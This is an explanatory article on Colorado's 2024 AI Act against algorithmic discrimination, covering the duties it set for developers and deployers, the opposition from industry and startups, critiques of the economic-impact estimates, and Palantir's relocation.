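# Industry and startup opposition to Robert Rodriguez's Colorado AI Act

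## What did Rodriguez's 2024 law require, and who opposed it?

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was a state law meant to keep AI systems from discriminating in decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. When Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, no other US state had passed an AI law as broad. Trade associations, investors and startup founders fought it for two years, and its main duties never took effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), which applies from 1 January 2027.

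Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the majority leader of the state Senate, sponsored both. He had also sponsored Colorado's 2021 consumer privacy law, the third of its kind in the country, and through that work he met James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who wanted to pass one too. They later joined a bipartisan group of legislators from many states, about 30 of them by Rodriguez's count on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026). The group met to learn about AI and agree on common definitions for their bills. Maroney drafted a bill for Connecticut, and Rodriguez introduced a similar one in Colorado. Rodriguez described his bill as a disclosure law with some risk assessment attached, and said he was puzzled by the resistance: "it's really asking them to try."

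### The duties in the 2024 Act

Most of the Act applied only to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defines a consequential decision as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a system could be high-risk even if a human made the final decision. The Act exempted systems intended for a narrow procedural task and a list of everyday tools, such as calculators and spam filters, but a listed tool lost its exemption if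 it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The law addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected trait such as race, age or disability. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) took the word "impact" to mean that the law covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than others, as well as deliberate bias.

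The duties are easiest to follow through an example. Suppose a software company sells a résumé-screening tool to a large Denver retailer. The software company is the developer. It had to give the retailer:

- a statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses
- a high-level summary of the training data
- the tool's known limitations and discrimination risks
- an account of how the company had tested for bias
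- guidance on using and monitoring the tool, and whatever else the retailer needed for its own assessment.

The developer also had to post a public summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If its own testing or a credible report from a customer showed that a system had discriminated, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew to be using that system.

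The retailer, as deployer, had more duties. It needed a risk management program that was reasonable for its size in light of a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework. It had to complete an impact assessment (a written review of the tool's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks) every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It also had to check annually that the tool was not discriminating, publish its own statement on its website, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general.

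Before making a hiring decision, the retailer also had to tell job applicants that it was using the tool and describe the tool in plain language. If it rejected someone, it had to give the main reasons, including how much the tool had contributed and what data the tool had used, and let the person correct any wrong data. The applicant could also appeal, and a human had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible.

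The law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement, provided that they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and passed along the developer's assessment. They still had to give people the notices and the appeal. Small developers had no equivalent exemption, which is partly why startups took such an interest in the bill.

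Each company in the example had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but did not have to guarantee a fair outcome. Rice and colleagues expected enforcers to weigh circumstances and industry standards instead of imposing strict liability. If a firm had carried out the duties above, the court would presume it had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. A firm also had an affirmative defense if it could prove that it had found and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and had otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

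Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which gave individuals no right to sue. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice. The penalty statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows up to $20,000 per violation, with a separate violation for each affected consumer or transaction. An earlier bill had removed a $500,000 cap on related violations, according to the Colorado Attorney General. In theory, a retailer that failed to notify 500 applicants risked penalties of up to $10 million. No company faced such a claim because the Act's duties never came into force.

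### Veto or amend

Much of the early testimony addressed the bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), which also covered generative AI systems, let district attorneys enforce it alongside the attorney general, and gave violators 60 days to fix a curable problem. Legislators removed all three provisions before the bill passed. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the Colorado startup Thumper AI, for example, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written testimony on 24 April 2024 that the bill amounted to a ban on releasing open-source models. Much of his testimony concerned the generative AI provisions that were later cut.

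Some opponents wanted no bill at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis for a veto on 7 May, the day before final passage. It mainly argued that nobody had analyzed where existing law fell short, and it wanted a detailed review before any legislation. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, also requested a veto on 10 May. It objected that the disclosure duties would expose business information to competitors, and it proposed strengthening Colorado's existing laws on discrimination, fair housing and equal pay, which apply whether or not a computer is involved.

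The Consumer Technology Association, the national body that runs the CES trade show, opposed the bill in committee as vague, overbroad and hardest on smaller firms. It also joined other groups in urging Polis to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A month after the signing, the association's vice president, Doug Johnson, said in Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024) that he looked forward to "repealing SB 205", and he wanted lighter rules set nationally.

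Others accepted the idea and haggled over the text. BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, praised the focus on high-risk uses, the impact assessments and the attorney general's exclusive role. It asked legislators to:

- limit consequential decisions to questions of eligibility, leaving out cost and terms
- strike the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general
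- drop the section on general-purpose models.

It got the third. The final Act kept "cost or terms" and the reporting duty.

TechNet, a national network of technology executives, also negotiated throughout the session. TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that TechNet's regional director, Ruthie Barko, conceded that the amendments had improved the bill but said most of the industry's concerns remained. By then, many technology companies had moved from opposing the bill to seeking changes.

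A week after the signing, sixteen organizations sent the governor the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). They asked for substantial amendments, rather than repeal, and for a part in the discussions of a state task force on AI. The opposition extended beyond software. The signatories included TechNet and Chamber of Progress, but also the American Financial Services Association, several payments groups and the Colorado Hospital Association. Finance and health care groups signed even though both sectors had already won partial exemptions. For example, the Act treated a bank as compliant if regulators examined it under equivalent AI rules, and it excluded certain AI recommendations that a health care provider had to act on.

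The most vocal organized critic within Colorado was the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies. It wrote to Polis the day before he signed the bill and shared the letter with The Colorado Sun (2024). It objected to the broad definition of AI and to the appeal right, which it feared people would use against any decision they disliked. The Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group, a network of more than 1,400 members, sent people to testify against the bill and later signed the joint letter. Neither the Colorado Technology Association nor the Colorado Chamber of Commerce was among the joint letter's sixteen signatories.

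The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records the positions several of these groups took at a hearing on 5 May 2025 about a bill Rodriguez had introduced to revise the Act. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce testified against the bill. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association asked to amend it. This testimony about the revision does not establish where the groups stood on the original Act in 2024.

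The technology industry was also divided. Workday, which sells human resources software and belongs to BSA, congratulated Polis on the law. The company had reason to like the framework, since key parts of the early bill matched Workday's own model legislation almost word for word, according to testimony from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit. The nonprofit wanted a much tougher law, with independent audits and a right for individuals to sue. Legislators adopted neither, but they did use its wording to require that notices be written in plain language and delivered directly to consumers. At its request, they also broadened the "substantial factor" test to cover outputs capable of altering a decision. Amendments narrowed some parts of the bill and expanded others, and they added some of the provisions industry disliked most in the final version, above all the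 right to appeal.

### The letter from 200 executives

The opposition that moved the governor fastest came from people who had mostly stayed out of the legislative session. By mid-June 2024, about 200 executives and investors had written to Polis to express their "collective concern", a phrase reported by Colorado Politics. The signatories named by The Colorado Sun (2024) included Dan Caruso, an investor and founder of the telecom company Zayo; Brad Feld, a venture capitalist at the Foundry Group; Bryan Leach, chief executive of the consumer app company Ibotta; and Kent Thiry, former chief executive of the dialysis company DaVita. Another signatory was David Cohen, chief executive of the startup accelerator Techstars, which he had started with Feld and Polis.

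Caruso gave the fullest public account of what they wanted. He agreed with the aim of protecting consumers but feared that the law would drive away investment, and he wanted legislators to narrow certain provisions early in 2025. He called the letter "the first step of the process." His position was closer to that of people who wanted to amend the law than to that of the groups that had asked for a veto. Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) responded quickly with a joint public letter promising to revise the law, which was then four weeks old.

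### The complaint about speed

Caruso said he had learned of the bill only after it became law. Groups that had followed it from the start complained in the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* that it had gone through the legislature in less than four weeks. They also said that because the sponsors wanted Colorado and Connecticut to pass matching laws, people in Denver had to watch the amendments to Maroney's bill to learn what would be added to their own a week or two later. Maroney's bill died after Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto, leaving only Colorado with a text designed for both states.

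The dates roughly support them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the bill's introduction on 10 April and final passage on 8 May, 28 days later. Legislators adopted nine amendments, eight of them in the last seven days. The House received the bill on 3 May, held its committee hearing the next day and passed it 41 to 22 on 8 May. The Center for Democracy & Technology, like industry, wanted more time, and had urged the committee to consult consumer and worker advocates before moving the bill.

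The Connecticut part of the complaint is weaker, because part of the industry had wanted the two bills to match. BSA asked Colorado to keep its bill aligned with Connecticut's and cited the version published there the day before the hearing. Matching bills were meant to prevent the patchwork of state laws that businesses said they feared.

Rodriguez argued against waiting at the time because AI would become harder to regulate the more "engrained" it became, and Congress had done nothing. He continued with the bill even when the Polis administration asked him to turn it into a task force. By January 2026, he had admitted on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast that the sponsors had probably not done the work they needed to do with small startups, though he maintained that he had consulted the technology industry "pretty aggressively".

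### Signed "with reservations"

Polis, who had made his career in internet businesses before politics, signed the bill "with reservations", which he listed in an attached letter. He warned of a "complex compliance regime", worried about a patchwork of state rules, and objected that the law regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". Michael Richards, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, thought the letter sounded more like a veto. Polis was able to sign because the duties would not begin until February 2026, and he told legislators and industry to use the time before then to fix the law.

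At an online event the following week, covered in Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026*, Rodriguez called the Act a "starting point" for other states and perhaps Congress to build on, and said he was open to "tweaking" it. "I commit to get this right," he told an audience that included lawmakers from at least a dozen states.

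## Were the law's terms too vague and its duties too heavy for small firms?

How much "tweaking" the Act needed depended largely on its definitions of "artificial intelligence system", "consequential decision" and "substantial factor". A firm had to work out whether its product met all three before it knew whether most of the duties applied. Opponents said the wording made this impossible, and that small firms could not afford to comply if the duties did apply.

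### The three definitions

The Act defined an AI system as any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs". *Notes on SB 24-205*, a critique sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024, argued that this describes a toaster, which takes a dial setting and works out how much heat to apply and for how long. It said lawsuits against toaster makers were unlikely, but that courts and investors would take such broad language as a sign that legislators wanted the law applied broadly. Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), a letter to the state's AI task force, argued that it was "difficult if not impossible" to define AI without regulating all consumer software. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the Act, similarly wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on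 Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) that AI and software "are not easily distinguished".

Rodriguez said on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast that the sponsors had taken some definitions from the European Union's AI Act. The critics were right that the definition of an AI system was broad, but this breadth mattered less than they suggested because most duties applied only to high-risk systems, such as those used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

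Dan Caruso told The Colorado Sun that a grocery store using AI at the register to scan and add up merchandise could face new reporting requirements, even if it had nothing to do with the AI inside. But the Act listed eight kinds of consequential decision, and selling groceries was not one of them. The register affects what a shopper pays, but the Act's phrase "cost or terms" referred only to the eight listed things, such as housing or insurance. The store would not have owed an impact assessment or a report to the attorney general for its register. Caruso was right that a business could have duties for AI it had not built. For example, the same store would be a deployer under the Act if it bought software to screen job applicants.

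A separate section required firms to tell consumers when they were interacting with any AI system, high-risk or not, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. A self-checkout machine that recognizes fruit by camera might therefore have needed a sign. This is uncertain because the section applied to a "deployer or other developer", and the Act defined a deployer as someone who uses a high-risk system. Rice and colleagues thought the section covered any business with consumer-facing AI, but read literally, it would exempt a grocer with no high-risk system. Rodriguez's bill to revise the Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), would have rewritten the definition of a deployer to include such businesses. Caruso was wrong about the reporting requirements, but his example does expose a drafting error.

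The term "consequential decision" also confused people. Rodriguez recalled a task force member who put photographs of medical equipment on a website, and whose lawyer had said that the Act applied because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez said it did not, "because you're not discriminating." He was probably right that the Act did not apply, but his reason was wrong, because deployers had to assess high-risk systems and notify people about them whether or not the systems discriminated. A better reason is that a photograph does not decide whether anyone gets health care. A lawyer's caution is understandable when even the Act's sponsor could misstate the test. Rodriguez conceded that the terms needed fine-tuning, and his 2025 bill would have limited "housing", for example, to buying or renting a primary residence.

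BSA's proposal to cover only decisions about eligibility would have been simpler, but it would have excluded a lot of potential discrimination. A bank would have had duties if it used AI to refuse someone a loan, but not if it used AI to offer that person a worse interest rate. Legislators rejected the limit but adopted BSA's phrase "provision or denial".

The third term, "substantial factor", drew the most persistent complaints. The Act's test was whether an AI system's output could alter the decision. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in its commentary *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers* (2024) that the Act did not explain how much a system had to contribute. The test sets a low bar, but it is clear enough for a tool that ranks résumés.

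Reason Foundation's example of software that filters out incomplete job applications is a harder case. The Act exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task" but never defined the phrase. Discarding an incomplete application looks procedural, but it can keep someone from getting a job. Logan Cerkovnik, the startup founder, had the opposite worry, that an employer could call AI-written résumé summaries a procedural task and escape the law. The vagueness complaint is strongest here. The 2025 bill would have helped by adding examples, such as sorting documents by date and detecting duplicate applications.

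Ruthie Barko, TechNet's regional director, suggested limiting the "substantial factor" test to decisions that no human reviews, according to TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* (2025). Firms would have found that rule easier to apply, but also easier to evade. The Center for Democracy & Technology had warned in 2024 that vendors almost always describe their tools as aids to a human decision-maker, and that an employer could have someone rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. A firm that concluded the law did not cover it would not have to tell applicants about the tool, so nobody could challenge that conclusion. The nonprofit pointed to New York City's AI hiring law, which covers only tools that dominate a decision. Researchers had found that few companies there were carrying out the required audits or disclosures. Rodriguez's 2025 bill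 moved partway toward TechNet's position by limiting some requirements to systems that were the "principal basis" for a decision.

### Declined card payments

The Colorado Bankers Association's best-known example concerned the 2025 bill, which never passed, rather than the Act itself. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the association's president, Jenifer Waller, told a Senate committee the bill would cover every approved or denied credit card, debit card or checking account transaction. She said that whenever a bank declined a payment as suspected fraud, it would have to notify the customer. She put credit card fraud at $275 million in the previous year.

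Her argument drew on several parts of the bill together. The bill replaced the Act's "financial or lending service" with a longer list that included "banking transactions". It defined an adverse decision to include denying someone a good or a service. It excluded anti-fraud tools from the high-risk category only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A tool could therefore lose its exclusion by blocking a payment, which is what fraud tools are designed to do. The bank might then owe the customer an explanation, a chance to correct the data and perhaps an appeal.

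This reading is plausible, but "every transaction" goes too far. A decision still had to have a "material legal or similarly significant effect", which a declined payment for coffee would be unlikely to have. The 2024 Act already had the condition on anti-fraud tools, along with a separate clause under which nothing in the law restricted a firm's ability to prevent fraud by means other than facial recognition. A bank could reasonably wonder, though, whether a duty to send notices counted as a restriction.

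The bankers had found a real but fixable defect. The exclusion was close to circular, because under it fraud tools were not high-risk unless they did what made any system high-risk. Rice and colleagues noted that critics might find the Act's whole list of excluded technologies redundant, and guessed that Rodriguez had included it for clarity and to win support. Rodriguez said in January 2026 that he had never meant to interfere with fraud detection and that the wording needed clarifying.

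### Overlap with existing discrimination law

Some opponents thought the Act was unnecessary because discrimination was already illegal, regardless of what tool a firm used. TechNet gave legislators a list of federal agencies that could already act, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department, and argued that new rules should only fill gaps.

The two sides also disagreed about what should count as discrimination. Lawyers call deliberate bias disparate treatment and unequal harm from a neutral-looking practice disparate impact. A résumé tool that marks down applicants for gaps in their work history will reject more women if more women than men took time off to raise children, even if the employer has no wish to exclude women. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent, though an employer can usually defend a practice that the job requires.

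Reason Foundation argued that most discrimination cases in Colorado require proof of intent, and that under the Act a statistical pattern would be enough. Governor Polis had raised the same concern about intent when he signed the bill. This objection was overstated. The Act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, which Rice and colleagues took as a possible sign that Rodriguez meant to apply existing law to AI without expanding it. Federal employment law has recognized disparate impact claims since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. A statistical pattern alone also did not make a firm liable under the Act, because the firm must have failed to use reasonable care.

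Still, the Act left it unclear how its rules would fit with ordinary civil rights claims. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which wanted a stronger law, also worried that courts might end up with contradictory standards for discrimination with and without an algorithm. The 2025 bill addressed this sensibly by defining algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law and naming the main statutes, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

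The Act added a duty to look for discrimination in advance and to tell people about the AI system. Existing law is of little use to a rejected applicant who does not know that software scored her résumé. If firms do not have to disclose their use of AI, few cases will come to light, which weakens Reason Foundation's argument that the Act was "a solution looking for a problem" because nobody had documented a case of AI discrimination in Colorado. Consumer advocates pointed to cases involving background checks, résumé screening and car insurance premiums, though The Colorado Sun's account does not place them in Colorado.

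### A company with 40 employees, then 60

Suppose a Colorado company buys a résumé-screening tool and uses its scores to decide whom to interview. With 40 employees, the company could avoid several of the duties. Under the Act as published by the Colorado General Assembly, it had to meet all of these conditions for as long as it used the tool:

- It had fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees.
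- It did not train the tool on its own data.
- It used the tool only as the developer intended and had disclosed.
- The tool continued to learn from data other than the company's own.
- It let applicants see any impact assessment that the developer had given it, if that assessment covered much the same ground as the one the Act otherwise required.

With 60 employees, the company would have had every duty in the table.

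| Duty | 40 employees, all conditions met | 60 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Yes |
| Tell applicants about the tool before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Give rejected applicants reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general | Yes | Yes |
| Run a risk management program | No | Yes |
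| Complete impact assessments and keep the records | No | Yes |
| Check the tool for discrimination every year | No | Yes |
| Publish a statement about its high-risk systems online | No | Yes |

If a smaller company rejected 200 people, it still had to send 200 explanations and offer 200 appeals, with human review where technically feasible. The 2025 bill would have dropped the appeal requirement where someone else had already taken the last opening.

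The exemption was also easy to lose. A company would lose it by training the tool on records of its past hires or by growing to 50 employees. If the training created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination, the company would also become a developer, with a second set of duties. Read strictly, the wording of the condition about learning could deny the exemption to a company using the simplest kind of product, because a tool that stops learning once sold does not "continue" to learn from anything.

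Several provisions lightened the listed duties for the company with 60 employees. It could hire a contractor to write the impact assessment, use one assessment for several comparable tools, or reuse a similar one written for another law. It needed to include only information it reasonably knew or could get, much of which the developer had to supply. The company did not have to file the assessment with the state, though the attorney general could ask for it.

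Weiser told legislators that impact assessments could be costly, that many deployers were "unprepared for such a requirement", and that developers should do the assessments instead. His view deserves weight, though he was also concerned about his own office, which he expected to face a "massive enforcement challenge" in policing so many deployers. Rodriguez said in 2026 that a "small mom and pop" probably lacked the capacity for many risk assessments. The Act already excused many such firms, but his remark applies to those that adapted a tool or had just passed 50 employees. His 2025 bill would have raised the threshold to 100 workers, according to The Colorado Sun.

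Startups that built AI tools had a stronger complaint because they had no size exemption. Many build their products on a large company's model. *Notes on SB 24-205* pointed out that they would have to document training data that the large company does not disclose. The final Act asked only for "high-level summaries" of the types of data, but it also required developers to describe how they had governed the training data and checked it for bias. It made no exception to that requirement for information a startup could not obtain. The 2025 bill would have excused some young developers from disclosure duties if they had raised less than $10 million and had annual revenue under $5 million.

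### Rodriguez's and Scherer's replies

Rodriguez consistently maintained that the duties on companies were modest. At a hearing on the original bill, he said it required a notice to consumers, risk assessments and "an accountability report when something goes wrong". In January 2026 he said, "My bill requires a risk assessment. Is that onerous?"

This described the bill's purpose fairly but left out the explanations, corrections and appeals that the Act required even the smallest deployers to offer, and the risk program and website statement it required of larger ones.

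He also stressed that a company had a defense if it "found it and fixed it", but the Denver Chamber complained in its *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) that businesses had no opportunity to cure a violation. Both were partly right. Legislators had cut the original bill's 60-day right to cure violations. The Act did include the defense Rodriguez described, but only for firms that also followed a recognized risk framework. The company with 40 employees did not need a risk program, but it would have had to follow such a framework to use the defense, so the defense was least useful to the firms with the fewest staff.

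Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Colorado Sun in June 2024 that business groups had been "spreading misinformation and fear-mongering" about "a largely industry-crafted bill". There is good evidence that industry helped to write it. Some passages matched Workday's model legislation, and Scherer's organization noted that the Connecticut working group behind the original text had four industry representatives and none from labor or civil rights groups. In Colorado, Hall & Evans' *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024) credited the firm and other insurance lobbyists with getting most of their industry exempted. The Denver Chamber, which opposed the bill, said it had also "secured several amendments".

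But most of the companies that shaped the bill were not the ones that later complained about it. A large software vendor with a compliance department could handle rules that a ten-person startup could not. The charge of misinformation fits the grocery example better than it fits the complaints about fraud tools or the phrase "narrow procedural task". Rodriguez had signed the June 2024 letter conceding that the Act needed "additional clarity". Scherer responded that the changes it proposed would "completely neuter the law".

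## Would the law have cost Colorado jobs, investment and companies?

Opponents also argued that if Colorado alone imposed these duties, founders would start companies elsewhere, investors would follow them, and established firms would move their headquarters. A commentary in Colorado Politics (2025) predicted that the Act would steer "cutting-edge investment and high-wage tech positions" to competing states. Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025) reported that Dan Caruso, who had signed the 2024 letter from 200 executives and investors, compared the Act to a state deciding in the late 1990s that it was "scared of the internet". Attorney General Phil Weiser, who shared the stage with him, called the Act "really problematic".

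The Act's main duties never took effect, so nobody could measure their economic effects. The evidence consists of forecasts, company statements and lists of companies that left Colorado while firms were still waiting for the law to take effect.

### A state acting alone

Colorado had the broadest law, but other states were regulating AI too. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lists Utah, Texas, Virginia and Connecticut among the states that had passed their own AI laws. In September 2025, S&P Global named Colorado, California, New York and Texas as the states with the most laws aimed directly at AI. Many of these laws required less of companies. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank that calls itself "a leading voice for free enterprise", noted that Utah's law required disclosure and that Texas's law dealt with discrimination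 by state agencies.

Moving out of Colorado would not have freed a company from the Act unless it also gave up its Colorado customers. The Act applied to anyone doing business in the state, and its main duties concerned decisions about Colorado residents. A company in Austin that sold a résumé-screening tool to a Denver retailer would have had the same duties as a competitor in Boulder. A Boulder company whose tool scored only Texans would have had few duties or none.

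Opponents had a better argument about Colorado's reputation. Caruso told The Colorado Sun in April 2026 that legislation and political rhetoric together were "sending a loud message" to investors to look elsewhere. An investor who sees the Act as a sign of what Colorado might do next could plausibly avoid the state even if the Act itself would cost a startup very little, but this effect is hard to test.

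### How 328 jobs became 30,359

The Common Sense Institute also produced the largest numbers in the debate. Its researchers, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025), in *Unintended Costs*, fed assumptions about the Act into REMI, a commercial model that estimates how a change in investment or costs spreads through a regional economy. Their lowest estimate for AI developers starts with three steps:

1. Colorado's gross domestic product (GDP) grows by $28 billion in 2026.
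2. The state attracts $10,426 of venture capital for every $1 million of GDP, so this growth brings in about $292 million.
3. The Act reduces that amount by 17%, or about $50 million.

Repeating this for each year to 2030 and running the results through REMI gives 328 fewer jobs in 2030. The 17% comes from a 2018 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of venture capital deals in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. They also found that the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The institute used this larger figure in what it called a "more likely scenario", which gives 764 fewer jobs.

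| Estimate | Assumed cut | What the institute cut | Fewer jobs in 2030 | Lower GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 17% | Growth in venture capital | 328 | $61 million |
| "More likely" | 39.6% | Growth in venture capital | 764 | $143 million |
| Headline | About 40% | The technology sector's contribution to GDP growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |

The last step multiplies the job losses by 40 without any new evidence. Jia, Jin and Wagman measured the size of venture deals in Europe. The institute applied their percentage to the growth of an industry that, by the institute's own figures, employs a tenth of Colorado's workers and produces a fifth of its GDP. Many companies in that industry take no venture capital, and many make nothing the Act would have covered, so even if investors put 40% less into each startup, there is no reason to expect the whole industry to grow 40% less.

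The comparison with the GDPR is also loose. The institute calls the GDPR an "AI regulation" in its methodology, but the GDPR governs almost every kind of personal data, so it affects far more companies than a law about high-risk AI systems. But a founder can leave Colorado more easily than Europe, which might make a state law more damaging to local investment.

The two lower estimates may be too low. The institute applied its percentages only to the venture capital that would come with one year's growth, leaving out the money Colorado firms already raise every year. The state's economy produces more than $500 billion a year, so by the institute's ratio it attracts over $5 billion in venture capital. A 17% fall in that total would be nearly $900 million, about eighteen times the institute's figure for 2026. The Act might have done more harm than the lowest estimate, but the institute did not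 show that the harm would have come close to the headline figure.

The institute also mislabeled a headline number. Its key findings list $8.9 billion as lost growth in personal income, but the body of the report lists that figure as lost business sales and puts lost personal income at $4.1 billion. The body is almost certainly right, because sales include goods that businesses sell to each other and so can exceed the $5.5 billion fall in GDP. The error more than doubled the loss of income shown in the key findings.

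### Assuming a 1% rise in costs

For deployers, the institute separately assumed that the Act would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Using the REMI model, it estimated that this would result in roughly 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030, including about 13,300 from the health care estimate and 11,000 from real estate.

The institute called 1% "highly conservative" and said it had chosen the number partly because there was little data. It also wanted to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do serious damage. The result therefore shows what a 1% rise in costs might do, but gives no evidence that the Act would cause one.

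There are good reasons to doubt that the law would have cost Colorado jobs, investment and companies. By the institute's figures, the state's roughly 259,000 health care workers earn an average of $76,417, or nearly $20 billion a year in total. One percent of that is about $198 million, and 1 percent of production costs would be more, since those also include buildings, equipment and drugs. Yet the institute estimated that all the state's employers together would spend only $49.7 million to $99.4 million to comply with the Act in hiring and other personnel decisions. Hospitals would have had other duties, such as when they used AI to decide who got treatment, but those would have had to be very expensive to make up the difference.

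The smaller estimate is more realistic, but it too rests on an assumption: that spending on human resources technology would rise by 5% to 10%. The institute introduced this range with the words "Although unknown". In the REMI model, a 10% rise results in 1,290 fewer jobs in 2026.

The institute also read the Act too broadly. It modeled a 1% cost increase for insurers, although insurance lobbyists said they had won an exemption for most of their industry. Young and colleagues' table of decisions that the Act would cover includes choosing which advertisements to show someone and setting prices on shopping sites. Neither is among the Act's eight kinds of consequential decision, unless the site sells something like insurance or housing. Their list of affected tasks in education also includes teachers' use of "audio-visual aids".

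Among public bodies, the institute warned mainly about schools and universities, which it said might freeze teachers' pay, delay hiring or increase class sizes to cover compliance costs. It estimated about 1,440 fewer jobs in 2030, a figure also based on the assumed 1% rise rather than on the price of an impact assessment or an appeal.

The institute acknowledged that it had mostly left out the effects on consumers, but added that "surely residents also will bear costs", without mentioning that they might benefit. Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application because of an error in her records, and she uses the Act to correct the error and gets the loan. The institute's method would count the bank's cost of handling the correction but not the value of the loan to her. The estimates therefore cannot show whether the Act would have done more harm than good, even if every assumption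 about costs were right.

### Palantir moves to Miami

On 17 February 2026 the data analytics company Palantir, the largest publicly traded company in Colorado, announced in a one-sentence post on X that it had moved its headquarters to Miami. It had moved to Denver from California in 2020. Governor Polis told reporters that the company had not notified him, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

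Opponents of the Act quickly found a possible reason for Palantir's departure in the company's annual reports. The Gazette's editorial *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* quoted Palantir's warning that compliance with AI rules "may be difficult, onerous, and costly". A commentary in Complete Colorado (2026) pointed out that Palantir had compared the Act to the European Union's AI law, and it told policymakers to "take notice".

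The quotation is accurate, but Palantir's warning also covers AI laws in the European Union, California, Utah and Texas, as well as voluntary commitments, some of which the company had signed. It appears among the risk factors, where public companies list almost anything that could hurt them. Palantir's list also includes cyberattacks, patent lawsuits and bugs in its own software. The Gazette noted that the company had also raised the Colorado law in the previous year's report and then stayed in Denver for another year.

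Florida is not among the states Palantir listed, which slightly supports the opponents' case. But the Act would still have applied to any covered business the company did in Colorado after moving to Florida.

Palantir gave no reason for leaving, and it had reasons other than the Act. Unions and immigrant rights groups had rallied outside its Denver headquarters on 23 January over its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Two of Colorado's Democratic members of Congress, Jason Crow and John Hickenlooper, had promised to give away donations connected to the company. Len Harris, a union organizer who had protested against Palantir, said in CBS News' *Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries* (2026) that no "one single thing" had driven it away. Harris thought the protests were a big factor, the Act added pressure, and weaker labor laws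 elsewhere were attractive. An organizer has a motive to credit the protests, just as business groups have a motive to blame the law.

It was also unclear whether Colorado had lost any jobs. Polis estimated that about 500 people worked at the Denver office, or up to 600 statewide counting indirect employment, but he did not know whether the move would affect them. The new headquarters was at first a co-working space north of Miami, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). Caufield, of the Common Sense Institute, told The Denver Gazette that the move hurt Colorado's reputation even if most of the local staff stayed. She may be right, but this is a much smaller claim than saying the Act drove out the company and its jobs.

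### The April 2026 letter

Two months later, more than 230 business and technology leaders signed an open letter, *Ensuring Colorado's Innovation Future*, warning that the foundation of the state's technology industry was "deteriorating". They cited Palantir's departure and said that founders and investors had come to see Colorado as less predictable and less competitive than other states.

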